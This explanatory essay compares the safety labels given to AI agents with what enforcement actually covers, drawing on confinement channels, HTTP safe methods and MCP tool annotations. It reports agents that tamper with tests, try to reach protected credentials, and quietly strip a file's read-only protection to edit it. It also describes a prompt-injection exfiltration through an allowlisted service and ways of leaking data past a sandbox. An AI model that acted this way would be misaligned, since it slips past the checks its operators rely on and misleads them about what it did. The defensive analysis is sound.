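# What "Read-Only", "Sandboxed" and "Offline" Guarantee for AI Agents

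## What a safety label promises and what enforcement covers

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. A company might use an agent to prepare its weekly sales report by querying the sales database, adding up the figures by region and writing two pages for a manager. Nobody watches it work. The employee who set it up saw the settings "read-only" for the database and "no internet access" for the machine, and concluded that little could go wrong.

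The two phrases are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. "Read-only" could mean that the database refuses every command that would alter a sales record, or that someone typed "do not change anything" into the agent's instructions. "No internet access" fits a machine with no network connection, but people also use it for a machine that can reach an internal service connected to the internet.

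The agent acts on anything outside its own text by making a tool call. The model produces a structured request, such as a database query or an instruction to save a file, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns a result. A side effect is any change or signal outside the agent that an action causes beyond the result it returns. For example, a database query returns rows, but it also takes up processor time and may add a line to a log. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and relies on its settings, in this case the company.

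A sandbox is a restricted environment for running a program. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends that a sandbox limit which files an agent can see, which network addresses it can reach, and which credentials it holds. The paper also states that sandboxing is "only effective if all relevant effects are mediated", meaning that every path by which the agent could affect something must be checked. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI systems in use, describes a sandboxed tool as able to operate "without affecting the broader system" but omits this condition. An operator who reads only that description has no reason to look for unchecked paths.

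### Label, enforcement and guarantee

A label is a vendor's short name for a safety property, such as "read-only" or "sandboxed". Enforcement is the mechanism that blocks or permits actions, such as a database role, a firewall, or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). A guarantee is what the enforcement rules out under stated assumptions.

Guarantees can be short and still exact. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), a paper on training agents that type commands, specifies its sandbox in four clauses. Let P be a process together with every process it starts, W a working folder, R a list of read-only locations and T a time limit. Then:

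- writes(P) ⊆ W
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R
- net(P) = ∅
- wall(P) ≤ T

Under the guarantee, P writes only inside the working folder, reads only there and in the listed locations, has no network traffic, and stops when its time is up. The enforcement consists of a Linux feature that limits which files a process may touch, the removal of outbound connections, and a watchdog that kills the session at the deadline. The guarantee holds for commands that an earlier filter has accepted, and it depends on the Linux kernel working as designed. Because its clauses are explicit, a reader can see that none limits how much memory or processor time P may use before the deadline, so P could still slow down a neighbouring program.

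The word "sandboxed" fits that specification, but it also fits quite different ones. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. According to its *Sandboxing* documentation page, sandboxed commands can by default write only in the current project folder, but can read the entire computer apart from certain denied folders. A proxy, a server that relays traffic, checks each requested host name against an approved list but does not inspect the contents of encrypted connections. These limits apply only to shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools follow a separate permission system, and when the agent controls the screen, it does so on the user's real desktop. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, unless the operator has configured it to stop instead. Anthropic also warns that prompts and the files the agent reads go to the model's provider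 with or without a sandbox.

Anthropic publishes these limits, so a careful operator can plan around them. But the software developer Simon Willison (2026) complains that vendors rarely document sandboxing products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. In a thread on Amazon's support forum, *Bedrock Agents Code Interpreter Execution Environment?*, a customer asked exactly what "sandboxed" meant for a tool that lets agents run code, and whether the tool could leak data from an attached file. The person who gave the accepted answer had tried the tool several times, got connection errors, and concluded that the sandbox had no internet access. The customer thanked them and said that documentation would help give confidence that this would not change. Such tests show that particular attempts failed on a particular day, but they cannot establish which other attempts would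 fail or what the vendor commits to keeping in place.

Sometimes a label is enforced by another model's judgement. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and a tag in the log marked approval as not required. The researchers concluded that a language model was sometimes deciding on the user's behalf, and the only way they found to prevent this was to revoke the tool. They also surveyed 21 permission systems built as research prototypes. Six had no threat model, which states whom a system defends against and what it protects, and none had a proof that its enforcement code was correct.

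### Lampson's confinement problem

The difficulty is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data, such as a payroll program on a firm's salary list, without the program passing the data on. He assumed that ordinary access control already works, so the program can touch only the data the customer hands over. The program may still do its job badly or leak its input to its owner. Bad work shows up as wrong output, but a leak generally leaves no sign, so a long run without visible trouble is weak evidence that an agent has not leaked its data.

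Lampson sorts the ways out into three kinds of channel.

**Storage channels** are places that the confined program can write to and somebody else can read, immediately or later. The obvious example is a file left where the owner will find it. A program can also signal without writing to a file. Some systems stop one program from opening a file for writing while another is reading it, so a program that tries to open the file for writing can tell whether it is in use. A program with permission only to read could therefore already send information in 1973, by opening and closing the file. For the sales agent, a list of recent queries that other database users can view would also be a storage channel.

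**Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program is allowed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for a service, since the service's owner must receive a copy and the amounts on it can encode data. A fixed format for bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder. The sales agent's legitimate channel is the report, which could include a customer's bank details in a footnote even if every firewall worked correctly.

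**Covert channels** are paths that nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can detect the difference in speed. The channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson points out that a suitable code can carry the message reliably as long as the effect on the machine is not zero. Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too. Debugging does not remove covert channels because they are typically side effects of trusted software working properly, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*.

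The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program. Lampson calls this rule sufficient but quite impractical, because even reading from a disk involves a call to the operating system. A weaker rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call other programs, but any that the customer does not trust must also be confined. The rule depends on the difference between direct access, where a program reaches a system itself, and transitive access, where it reaches the system through a permitted service. An agent with no internet connection has transitive access to the internet if it can call a service that is connected. A service of this kind was involved in OpenAI's test-environment incident of July 2026.

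Lampson proposes masking for leaks through bills and machine load. The customer determines what goes into the channel, for instance by computing the bill from published rates, and the operating system holds the program to it, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. This can make the system much less efficient, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage may accept a limit on how much information the channel carries instead. Lampson also doubts that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so in practice a claim of confinement covers only the channels that have been listed. Noninterference, a stricter property from later theory, requires that one party's actions make no difference to what another can observe, but even the proofs for the seL4 operating-system kernel do not cover timing.

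Lampson had in mind a program whose owner wants the data, and the makers of the sales agent presumably do not. For most companies, signalling through processor load is a remote concern. Storage and legitimate channels are a more immediate one, because an agent can leak data through them even if its makers don't want the data. It can put too much into a report, or follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document it reads, an attack known as prompt injection.

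### Three things "safe" can mean

Security engineers distinguish three properties that people often just call "safety". Integrity means nothing changes without authorisation. Confidentiality means nobody learns what they should not. Availability means the service stays usable for the people who depend on it.

"Read-only" protects integrity at most. It usually covers only the records themselves, so a read may still add to a log or set off a trigger, an automatic reaction by another system to something the agent did. The label does not protect confidentiality, because reading is the one permission that a leak requires. The sales agent's other label, "no internet access", does concern confidentiality, but it closes only one of several routes by which data could leave.

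Availability tends to be overlooked. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli et al., 2025) estimates that a single agent could in theory issue hundreds or thousands of requests a second. Agents lack a human analyst's familiarity with the data, so they explore it. The researchers recorded OpenAI's o3 model making two attempts at each of 22 tasks that required combining two databases. An average attempt took 12.67 queries, of which only 1.26 were meant to answer the whole question. The rest inspected tables and columns or tested parts of an answer.

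Running many attempts in parallel can strain a database, even though a dozen queries will not. Operators have a reason to do it, because in a second experiment by Liu and colleagues, success rates rose by 14% to 70% as the number of attempts grew. Much of the extra work was duplicated. Across 50 attempts at the same problem, the distinct pieces of query were often less than 10–20% of the total. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) likewise predicts that databases will face thousands of simultaneous small probes, a pattern their designers did not tune them for. These probes can all be reads, so a read-only role would allow them. A limit on the rate of queries would help, but it has to be enforced separately.

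### Why the gap matters more with agents

Agents differ in both volume and persistence from the people for whom most of these labels were coined. An analyst who meets an "access denied" message will often ask a colleague or drop the matter. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under increasingly strict policies. The strictest combined a short list of reachable network addresses, a file system that was read-only outside a small workspace, and no administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they met them only as ordinary error messages. Some agents retried, some looked for another route and some gave up. The additional failures came mostly from runs that timed out or finished with a wrong solution, and seldom from runs that stopped early. Costs rose by as much as 167.3%.

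Operators often want an agent to look for another route when one is blocked. For 32 of the 89 tasks, the benchmark's own solution no longer worked under the strict policy, and the researchers had to write one that complied. The search becomes dangerous when the agent finds a route that nobody thought to close. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on obstacles they could not legitimately remove. In the paired runs, every unsafe request came after the agent already had enough evidence that it was stuck. These requests included attempts to access protected credentials and tamper with tests. They appeared in 18.0% of runs for Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 4.2% or fewer for the next three models, and largely disappeared once the agents had a way to report that they were blocked.

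*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that found it could not edit a file during a large code revision. The agent stated that the file was read-only, removed the protection, made the edit and never mentioned having done so. Another agent looked at the file's permissions once, changed nothing, and offered its edit as a patch for someone with write access. The read-only label was accurate when the first agent found it, but that agent had the power to change the setting that made it accurate. According to Anthropic's May 2026 engineering article *How we contain Claude across products*, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, including paths around restrictions that nobody wrote down.

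The third difference is that operators watch less closely because of the label. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only permissions, and 82.2% were more likely to approve requests in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees said that they paid less attention to requests in such an environment. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, but the read-only result is so lopsided that the label very likely makes people less cautious. Vendors also use sandboxing to reduce how much operators review. Claude Code has a mode in which sandboxed commands run without approval, and Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

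A good argument for this trade is that people are bad at reviewing prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers caught it. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated reviewer, but independent figures also support this argument. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. They did this most often for access to the internet, outside services and connected tools.

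An operator who replaces approval prompts with a sandbox probably gives up little protection for the actions the sandbox covers. For other actions, there is no longer a mechanism or a person to stop the agent. Those actions may also go unrecorded, since only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

### Five questions for any label

Five questions separate the layers in a particular case:

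1. What label did the vendor or developer attach?
2. What did operators take it to mean?
3. What did the mechanism enforce?
4. What lay outside the enforcement?
5. What did those responsible change afterwards?

A flaw that an outsider reported in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, shows how a safety label's promise can differ from what enforcement covers. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine with an allowlist, a list of the only internet domains it could contact. Anthropic had understood the list as a filter on destinations, and the proxy enforced that, but it did not control what the agent could do at an approved destination. One approved destination was Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function and which also accepts file uploads to any customer's account. Hidden instructions in a malicious document could therefore steer the agent into sending a user's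 files to an attacker's account, over what Lampson would have called a legitimate channel. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. The company changed the proxy to pass only requests carrying the session's own credential, and it now recommends treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function reachable at that address.

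## Web requests that only read: HTTP's "safe" methods

An allowlist limits where an agent can send requests. An operator can also limit which kinds of request the agent sends. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to communicate with web servers, has distinguished between kinds of request since the 1990s. Each request starts with a method, a single word specifying what the client (the program making the request) is asking the server to do. For example, GET requests a copy of a page, and DELETE requests that the server remove it. The HTTP standard labels some methods "safe". A developer who wants to give an agent read-only access to a web service can allow GET requests, perhaps along with the other safe methods, and refuse the rest.

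### What the standard means by "safe"

The current standard is RFC 9110, from June 2022. (RFC stands for Request for Comments, the series in which most internet standards appear.) Its text is in Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references*, part of the documentation for a program that stores copies of web pages. It defines eight methods:

| Method | What the client asks the server to do | Safe? |
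|---|---|---|
| GET | Send a current copy of a page or other resource | Yes |
| HEAD | Send the details about a resource without its content | Yes |
| OPTIONS | Describe the ways of communicating with a resource | Yes |
| TRACE | Send the request back, as a test | Yes |
| POST | Process the data in the request, such as a completed form | No |
| PUT | Replace a resource with the data in the request | No |
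| DELETE | Remove a resource | No |
| CONNECT | Open a tunnel to another server | No |

Safe methods are "essentially read-only", meaning that the client does not request or expect any change on the server. Reasonable use of them also should not cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden on the server.

This definition covers only what the client wants and expects. RFC 9110 explicitly allows a server to respond to a safe request by doing something harmful or something that is not read-only. The client did not ask for that behaviour and "cannot be held accountable for it". For example, most servers log every request, which counts as safe even though the log might eventually fill the available storage and make the server fail. Clicking an advertisement also sends a safe request, which often charges the advertiser's account.

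*URIs, Addressability, and the use of HTTP GET and POST* (Jacobs, 2004) compares a GET request to a question and a POST request to an order. It is guidance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web. Opening a page with a visitor counter changes the count on the server, but the request is still safe because visitors don't commit themselves to anything by being counted.

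Clients can't see inside the server, so a definition of safety based on what the server does would be of little use to them. The HTTP/1.0 specification, as recorded in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, already noted that nobody can ensure that a GET request has no side effects, and that some sites consider those side effects a feature. When a working group discussed the wording again years later, Rose (2017) also assumed that the client alone has to judge safety, because it can't know what the server is doing.

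The label was also meant for automation from the start. Search engines use crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and read what they find. A crawler has no way to check with every site's owner what each link does. Under RFC 9110, it can still send GET requests "without fear of causing harm". The site's owner, who can find out what the links do, must disable any unsafe action, such as deleting a page, for requests that use safe methods.

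"Safe" is therefore closer to a rule about liability than to a guarantee. HTTP has no mechanism that makes a server comply, and under the standard, whether a method's meaning is implemented depends on the resource. Skill-wiki's *Http Method Semantics*, a reference entry for AI agents, defines "safe" as "no side effects", a much stronger claim than the standard makes. An agent or developer relying on that entry would have no reason to check what a GET request triggers.

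### Google's Web Accelerator

In May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing partly by fetching pages before the user asked for them. It sent GET requests for links on the page the user was viewing.

Some of those links triggered actions. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that a few customers of 37signals, which made the web applications Basecamp and Backpack, had complained about deleted accounts. 37signals had put deletion and other important functions behind ordinary links, and the Accelerator was following them. The company blocked the program within 30 minutes of working this out. Another user told Hicks that he could no longer use his Apple email account because every click took him back to the sign-in page. He suspected that the Accelerator was following the sign-out link as soon as he signed in.

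Some developers had thought that automated software could not reach such links because users had to log in to see them. The Accelerator acted for users who had already logged in, so the login did not stop it. Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that it also bypassed the prompts that asked users to confirm a deletion. Similarly, an agent that works through an employee's account can see every link the employee can see, and the server will treat its requests as the employee's own.

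Developers disagreed about whose fault this was. On a web standards mailing list, Sivonen (2005) wrote that the delete links were "objectively wrong" under the standard, and that Google was free to follow them and was not responsible for the results. Sivonen also thought that a delete control should never look like a link, because people expect a link to fetch something and a button to do something. The W3C's guidance supported this side. A year earlier, Jacobs had described a mailing list that confirmed a subscription as soon as the user opened a link. If a mail program fetched the link in advance, it would subscribe the user without their knowledge, and the server would be at fault.

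One argument against Google was based on the standard's wording. The version in force in 2005, quoted in Bicking's *GWA and RFC 2616*, said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything other than retrieve. Willison noted that in RFCs this phrase allows exceptions when a developer has weighed the consequences. Critics also argued more broadly that Google had ignored how people really built websites. Bicking's *Google at it again* (2005) compared the company to an adult who pretends not to understand a child who says "ain't". HTML, the language of web pages, had no simple way to make a link send a POST request, so developers who wanted a link had used GET. In *Google* (2005), DHH (the 37signals programmer David Heinemeier Hansson) agreed that POST was the better method for changing data, but asked Google to recall the product until it could work with the web as it was.

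Google had tried to allow for imperfect sites. Marissa Mayer, then its director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the Accelerator skipped links with a question mark in the address because Google assumed that links performing an action would usually contain one. She accepted that this assumption might be wrong. The standard does not require sites to follow this pattern.

According to the standard, the sites were at fault, and their developers largely came to agree. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that deletion should technically have used a button. Backpack switched to POST within days. Willison changed his mind after realising that a malicious page could make a logged-in user's browser send the same dangerous GET requests, with or without the Accelerator. He then learned that POST doesn't stop this attack either. Under the current standard, which is stricter than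 the 2005 version, site owners "MUST" disable unsafe actions for safe methods.

The standard settles who is to blame for a deleted account, but it does not restore the account. An operator who points an agent at an old internal web application takes the same risk that Google's users took. Bicking argued that unsafe links were as old as the web and that it was unrealistic to expect people to fix unmaintained applications. Some of those applications are probably still running inside companies.

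Bicking also gave an example of a side effect that better design would not eliminate. Opening an email in a web application is clearly a read, but the application should also mark the message as read, because users want it to. If an agent goes through an employee's inbox to write a summary, the employee may come back to find no unread messages and miss one that needed a reply.

### Mail scanners that unsubscribed people

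A similar problem with email led to a change in the standards. Senders of mailing lists can include an unsubscribe web address in a message's header, the part that mail programs process and readers seldom see. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (RFC 8058; Levine and Herkula, 2017) describes how anti-spam software often fetches every address in the header automatically. Senders could not tell these requests from a person's, so if fetching the address was enough to unsubscribe, people lost subscriptions they wanted to keep.

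Senders dealt with this by showing a confirmation page with a button that only a person would press. But people who find it hard to unsubscribe tend to report the messages as junk instead, which makes mail systems less likely to deliver the sender's other mail. The extra step also ruled out unsubscribing people automatically, for example when a mail provider closes an abandoned account.

Levine and Herkula solved this by moving the unsubscribe action from GET to POST. The sender adds a second header line to indicate that a POST request to the same address will unsubscribe the recipient immediately. Scanners can still send GET requests, which lead only to the confirmation page. A mail program must not send the POST request without the user's consent, but RFC 8058 doesn't specify when or how to get it. The sender should include a hard-to-forge code in the address so that outsiders can't unsubscribe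 people by guessing. The sender's server must not redirect the request, because many browsers have turned redirected POST requests into GET requests.

This is a good fix because the sender no longer has to work out whether a person or a program is reading, but it protects only subscribers to lists that adopt it. An agent that opens links in messages to read the linked pages could still unsubscribe its user from a list whose sender acts on a plain GET request.

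Fetching something linked in an email can give the sender information even if the server changes nothing for the recipient. Levine and Herkula mention that a sender can put an image link in a message and learn that the address is in use if someone fetches the image.

### What reading costs the server

The standard's definition of "safe" assumes "reasonable use", but software can read far more than a person would. A blog post from the Accelerator dispute, ilia.ws' *google web accelerator and the dangers of prefetching*, gives the example of a visitor who looks at two pages while the program downloads 80. The server has to generate all 80, which can slow the site for other visitors.

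The bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from the sites of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, grew by 50% from January 2024 to the spring of 2025, according to *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025). Most of the growth came from programs collecting images for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve.

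The difference comes from caching. As Petrillo and Müller explained to internet engineers in July 2025 in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Wikimedia has two main data centres and five smaller caching centres around the world. When a reader opens an article, the nearest centre keeps a copy and can give it to the next reader using few resources. If nobody nearby has asked for the article in a while, the request goes to a main data centre, which has to look up the page. People tend to read the same popular articles, while crawlers work through everything, including pages that hardly anyone visits, so more of the crawlers' requests reach a main data centre.

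If the two percentages cover the same sites, each page view by a bot produced roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a page view by a person. Both figures depend on recognising bots, which is difficult. Mueller and colleagues noticed the problem because only a fraction of the expensive traffic ran JavaScript, code in web pages that browsers normally execute. A bot that controls a real browser would pass that test. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that the Foundation later re-examined a rise in visits in May and June 2025 and attributed much of it to bots designed to look like human visitors. The 35% could therefore be too low, and the number of visits may have changed a lot since 2025.

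The extra load left Wikipedia with less spare capacity for busy days, though it did not take the site offline. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. Many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues say the Foundation should have been able to absorb the surge, and they blame higher everyday traffic for the slowdown. Human readers caused the surge, so the bots were at most a contributing cause of the slowdown.

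Not every Wikipedia volunteer blamed only the bots' owners. Under a reprint of the article in *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, an editor called HaeB pointed out that the Foundation had not offered a bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to request the files one at a time. Mueller replied that bots also scrape text that is available in bulk, because their owners want one tool that works on every site. Both points seem right. A bulk download would help researchers and careful companies, but it would not stop crawlers that treat Wikipedia like any other website.

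The Foundation has responded with an updated policy that limits bots to two simultaneous downloads of media files and a total speed of 25 megabits per second. Petrillo and Müller described plans to set different levels of access and to enforce limits across all automated traffic. They also said some bots get around such limits or ignore a site's list of pages it does not want crawled. Illyes (2025) warns that crawling can slow a site down or take it offline, and proposes rules that would require crawlers to back off when a server reports errors.

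All of this traffic could consist of GET requests, so a rule about methods would not reduce it. An agent checking an obscure fact will probably open rarely read pages too. As with database queries, the operator needs a separate limit on request rate.

### Giving an agent only GET

Suppose the company with the sales agent keeps its customer records in a web service. A developer gives the agent a tool that can send only GET requests to the service, and calls the tool "read-only". If the developer connects the tool through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to tools, they can also mark it as read-only with an annotation called readOnlyHint.

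The filter blocks every POST, PUT and DELETE request made through the tool. The method is the first word of the request, so ordinary software can check it without judging what the agent intends. If the service follows the HTTP standard, the filter also prevents the agent from requesting a change to a customer's record through the tool.

A filter on HTTP methods has to run where the method is visible. A tool that builds the requests itself can easily restrict the method, but a proxy between the agent and the internet often can't, because encryption hides everything except the destination. For instance, the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox could not apply a GET-only rule to encrypted connections.

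An agent that uses a browser could also send an unsafe request merely by opening a page, because web pages contain code that sends requests of its own. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* reports that even Google's crawlers send some PUT, PATCH (a method for partial changes) and DELETE requests because of scripts on the pages they load. These and two other uncommon methods make up less than 1.5% of the crawlers' requests. A filter that covers the whole browser would block such requests, but might also stop the page from displaying properly.

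GET-only filters also block some harmless reads. Many services use POST for searches, sometimes because the search terms are too long to fit in an address. A newer safe method, QUERY, now standardized as RFC 10008, lets a client send a long search in the body of the request. The draft text, IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), classes QUERY as safe but allows for a server using memory and computing power to answer, or even creating new resources to hold the results. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list of methods, marks each one as safe or not. Since the list can grow, a developer who allows "all safe methods" should write down which ones.

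The filter has no control over what a service does with the requests it lets through. A GET request might sign the employee out, mark a message as read, confirm a subscription or, in a badly built application, delete an account. Client software may also repeat a GET request automatically if the connection fails, because the standard treats repeating it as harmless. As with safety, this assumption covers only the effect the client asked for, so repeating a request that charges an advertiser could charge the advertiser twice.

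The most serious gap concerns confidentiality. A GET request sends information as well as fetching it, because the server receives the full address, which can contain data. RFC 9110 warns that a search form that uses GET can put sensitive information into the address. An agent following hidden instructions could put a customer's details there too, and the filter would treat the request as an ordinary read. A short allowlist would reduce this risk by limiting who can receive the address, provided that the company would trust every destination on it with the data.

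The company can limit unwanted changes on the server by giving the agent a separate account without permission to delete or edit. The service should then refuse a deletion whether the request arrives as GET or DELETE. 37signals' customers had no such protection, because the Accelerator used their own accounts.

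## Tools that describe themselves as read-only: annotations in the Model Context Protocol

The developer who built the GET-only tool could check what it did. When an operator connects an agent to a tool that someone else wrote, "read-only" is the supplier's own description of the code. MCP has a standard field for this description.

### How a tool reaches an agent

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that searches customer records or one that sends email. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat program or a coding agent. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the host requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language, the format of the inputs and, optionally, annotations. The model uses this information to choose a tool. The host then sends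 the tool's name and inputs to the server, which runs the tool's code and returns a result.

The model receives the tool's description but not its code. If the server runs on the supplier's machines, the operator can't see the code either. The supplier can change the code later without changing the description, so even the findings of a careful check at installation may become outdated.

The annotations include four hints, each either true or false. A Model Context Protocol blog post from March 2026 lists their defaults and gives examples of what a host might do with them:

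| Hint | Meaning if true | Default if missing | Possible response to "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
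| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are cautious. A host that follows them assumes a tool without annotations might destroy data, do more damage if called twice, and contact any outside system. The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that are not read-only.

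Documentation for tool suppliers defines "read-only" in different ways. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a Model Context Protocol reference page for C# programmers, states that read-only tools have no side effects "beyond computational resource usage" and do not create, update or delete data in any system. Taken literally, this excludes a tool that logs each search, although HTTP's definition of "safe" allows such logging. OpenAI tells developers who submit apps for ChatGPT to use the read-only hint if a tool only retrieves or lists data and changes nothing outside ChatGPT.

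Neither version limits the load on the server or protects confidentiality. A web search tool can truthfully carry the read-only hint while sending the user's search terms to another company. openWorldHint is more relevant to confidentiality, but OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* says a supplier can set it to false for a tool confined to a private account, even if the service runs on somebody else's computers. A value of false therefore doesn't mean that the data stays with the operator.

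### From a hint to a skipped approval

The specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it does not define which servers are trusted. According to the March 2026 blog post, most hosts trust any server that has been installed. If so, the rule offers little protection, because a host has no reason to read annotations from a server that isn't installed.

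Some hosts use the hints to decide whether a tool call needs the user's confirmation. ChatGPT's developer mode requires confirmation for write actions by default, and it treats every tool as a write action unless it is marked with readOnlyHint. A tool's supplier can therefore remove the step where the user would have seen the call by setting the hint.

OpenAI is more careful in Codex, its coding agent, which always asks for approval if a tool is marked destructive, even if it is also marked read-only. The code editor Visual Studio Code skips its prompt for tools with a read-only hint, according to researchers who read its source code. But Visual Studio Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* says annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants", and warns developers not to assume that the hint bypasses approval, since session permissions and company policy also affect whether approval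 is needed.

### How often descriptions match the code

Researchers can compare a tool's description with its code if the supplier has published both. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for tools from 2,214 servers written in Python.

One example is a tool described as a weather lookup. The code returns the weather, but it also saves the city in a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had an innocent reason, such as improving later recommendations, but the user unknowingly leaves a record of the places they asked about.

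Shi and colleagues define the problem formally. Let Φ_claim be the functions that the description claims and Φ_act the functions that the code performs. Let Ψ_claim be the effects on the environment that the description discloses and Ψ_act the effects that the code produces. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

The described functions must match the actual ones exactly, so a description fails if it adds or omits any. The rule for effects is looser. A supplier may list effects that never occur but must list all those that do. The weather tool fails because its description mentions none of its three extra effects.

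The researchers distinguish three kinds of undeclared side effect, which they illustrate with a tool that claims to search local files by name:

- **Resource overconsumption:** the tool builds an index of the whole disk before it searches.
- **State mutation:** it changes the permissions on the folder it searches.
- **Data leakage:** it uploads the search terms to a remote server.

These roughly correspond to failures of availability, integrity and confidentiality. Even an accurate read-only hint would rule out only the state mutation.

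Shi and colleagues built a program, DCIChecker, to check whether the descriptions of thousands of tools match their code. It extracts each tool's description and gathers the code behind it, following calls to helper functions up to three levels deep and noting sensitive operations such as network requests. It then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether the description and code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt has the model weigh both sets of reasons.

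Asking about both consistency and inconsistency matters because the wording of a question sways the model's answer. On 400 real tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the model found only 47.21% of the inconsistent ones when asked just about consistency. It found all of them when asked just about inconsistency, but 21.2% of the tools it flagged were consistent. The full procedure found 97.46% of the inconsistent tools, and 96.00% of its flags were correct.

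The 97.46% is probably too high for the whole collection. Half of the 400 test tools were ones that DCIChecker had flagged, but it flagged only about one in nine of all the tools it checked. It missed five inconsistent tools among the 200 unflagged ones. At that rate, it would have found about 83% of the inconsistent tools in the full collection and missed almost 380. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that the study's main figures are too low.

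DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%). It could not check another 2,170 because they had no description, and excluding these raises the share to 11.20%. Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35.00%) had at least one flagged tool, and 183 accounted for 60.30% of the cases.

Mismatched functionality made up 75.2% of cases, and the most common type was a description that promised something the code could not do. One tool advertised weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. An agent that picks such a tool will usually just fail at its task. Undeclared side effects made up the other 24.8%, or about 470 tools. The researchers counted each case only under its main type, so some of the mismatched tools also had undeclared effects.

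Some individual cases are more worrying than the averages. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as running database queries "safely", but it accepted any command and saved the changes. A third was described as getting the user's explicit approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order straight away.

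Shi and colleagues found that suppliers often get tool descriptions wrong. They compared code with names, input formats and descriptions, but not with annotations, so their results don't show how often a read-only hint is false. However, a supplier who forgets to update a description after changing the code could easily forget the hint too.

### What suppliers actually declare

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted the hints. They took a copy of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested a tool list from every server with a remote address. Of the 9,234 servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, with 98,291 tools in total. They did not call any tools, and they left out servers that required installation.

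At first sight, suppliers use the hints widely. But a single publisher, listed as pipeworx-io, supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on every one:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint set | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints set | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| destructiveHint set on a tool marked read-only | 52.8% | 26.0% |
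| destructiveHint set on a tool not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Tool declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

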